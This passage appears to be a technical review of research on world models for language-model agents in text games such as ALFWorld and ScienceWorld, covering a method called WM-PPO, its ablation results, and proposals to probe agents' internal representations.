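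Another control produced objective mismatch in a language model, with prediction improving while action got worse. The researchers took the rewards based on mismatched observations and shuffled them among attempts at the same prediction. Prediction accuracy rose by 22.3 points because the model no longer learned to give wrong answers, but single-attempt success with the list fell by 2.8 points.

### Which changes matter for success

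Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* that opening a cabinet in a text world may produce a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug produces a short confirmation that may decide the task. A loss summed over words gives the list more weight than the confirmation, much as a pixel loss gives a large background more weight than a small ball.

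Several recent methods therefore change what counts as a good prediction. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, describes a method that rewards a predicted observation if it would make the agent as likely to take the recorded next action as the true observation would. The model's predictions matched the true text exactly about as often as before, but became considerably more consistent with the true world over whole tasks. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) instead asks the agent what it is unsure about and builds the training targets from its answers. It reports better results than next-observation training, but trained only Qwen models.

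Gao and colleagues keep ordinary next-observation prediction but use it differently. Their method, WM-PPO, adds a separate world model to PPO. PPO already trains a critic, a network that estimates how likely the agent is to succeed from its current situation. At each step the policy proposes four actions and carries out the first. The world model predicts what would follow each distinct action, and the critic estimates the chance of success from each predicted outcome.

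The policy then learns to favour the action with the best predicted outcome. If one of the four proposed actions is best, it receives a training signal of +0.75 and the other three receive −0.25 each, all multiplied by a reliability weight. The researchers set that weight by returning to earlier points in real episodes, trying a different action and seeing which choice works out better. The average value of the four proposals is an extra target for the critic. The world model keeps learning from new episodes during training, but the policy acts without it afterwards.

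The table compares success rates at the end of training for Qwen3-4B, a smaller language model. All versions started from the same brief PPO training, after which success rates were 27.0% on ALFWorld and 20.8% on ScienceWorld.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with the extra branches, but no predictions | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Ranking actions by a directly learned value | 84.4% | 46.1% |
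| Ranking actions with a frozen world model | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| Ranking actions with an updated world model | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| Full WM-PPO, which also trains the critic on predictions | 87.5% | 52.9% |
| PPO whose policy also learns to predict observations | 85.4% | 35.6% |

WM-PPO improved on PPO by 24.0 points on ALFWorld, with 3% fewer real steps, and by 13.6 points on ScienceWorld, with 13% more real steps. It used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours per round of training as PPO.

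Not all of that improvement comes from prediction. The extra branches alone account for 15 of the 24 points on ALFWorld, though this split is uncertain because individual PPO runs ranged from 52.2% to 70.1%. Learning the value of each action directly, without prediction, came within 4.0 points of the corresponding world-model version on ALFWorld and within 1.1 on ScienceWorld. Predictions helped most clearly on ScienceWorld, where also using them to train the critic added 5.8 points. But Gao and colleagues didn't give the version with directly learned values a similar extra target, which would have made the comparison fairer.

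Updating the world model during training seems to matter. With a frozen model, success in both worlds fell below that of the branches alone. Late in ScienceWorld training, when the method strongly favored one action and the two real outcomes differed, its choice was correct 53% to 64% of the time with the frozen model and 88% to 93% with an updated one. The frozen version had only one training run, but its failure is what we would expect if correct content mattered.

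A smaller experiment on ALFWorld tests this more directly by holding the policy and critic fixed. At each step, the agent picked one of four proposed actions. It succeeded 56.9% of the time when it followed the most common proposal. When it chose using the critic's evaluations of predicted observations, better predictions led to better choices. It succeeded 61.7% of the time with an untrained world model, 66.4% with a trained one, and 70.4% when the critic was given the true next observations instead.

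That difference in use may reconcile the two studies. Che and colleagues trained one model to write predictions and then asked it for actions, but nothing forced the actions to depend on what it had learned about the world. In WM-PPO, a wrong prediction can directly favour the wrong action. The last row of the table covers an intermediate case, a method from *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026). That paper argues that earlier studies demonstrate the value of predicting observations for decisions. Gao and colleagues ran the method once in each world, and its extra loss helped greatly on ALFWorld but left the agent slightly below PPO on ScienceWorld. Neither result shows whether correct content was responsible. Training the world model in WM-PPO on mismatched observations would test this for their method too.

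### What a probe would add

The text studies measure the agents' predictions and actions, not their representations. Che and colleagues come closest to measuring representations with a comparison at 710 fixed decision points, where they scored how much more likely each model rated the true next observation than a wrong one. Training on true rather than mismatched observations multiplied the odds in favour of the true next observation by nearly 10,000, but the two agents still chose similar actions after reasoning.

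There are at least two possible explanations. The agent with mismatched targets may still represent the household correctly, and training may have changed only what it writes when asked for a prediction. Or its representation may have worsened in ways these tasks don't expose. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by probing all four models, while they act, for simple facts such as whether the apple is hot or the cabinet is open.

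Probing agents in text worlds is feasible. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) applied linear probes to language-model agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, across layers and time steps. *SelfIE* (2024) describes a probe for TextWorld, a generator of text games, that uses a model's activations after a series of actions to classify an object as being in one of two states.

The probe should separate facts the agent has observed from those it can only infer. An agent that hasn't opened the fridge can't see what is inside, but *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) notes that a model with experience of many similar worlds may make a good guess. The probe should also test for facts that the next observation won't mention. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* gives an example of a process in which the belief state and the next-token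 probabilities are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe can tell which one a model tracks. In ALFWorld, a better test would be whether the agent still represents a plate as dirty while it walks to the cabinet, when the plate's state affects whether the task succeeds but not what the agent reads next.
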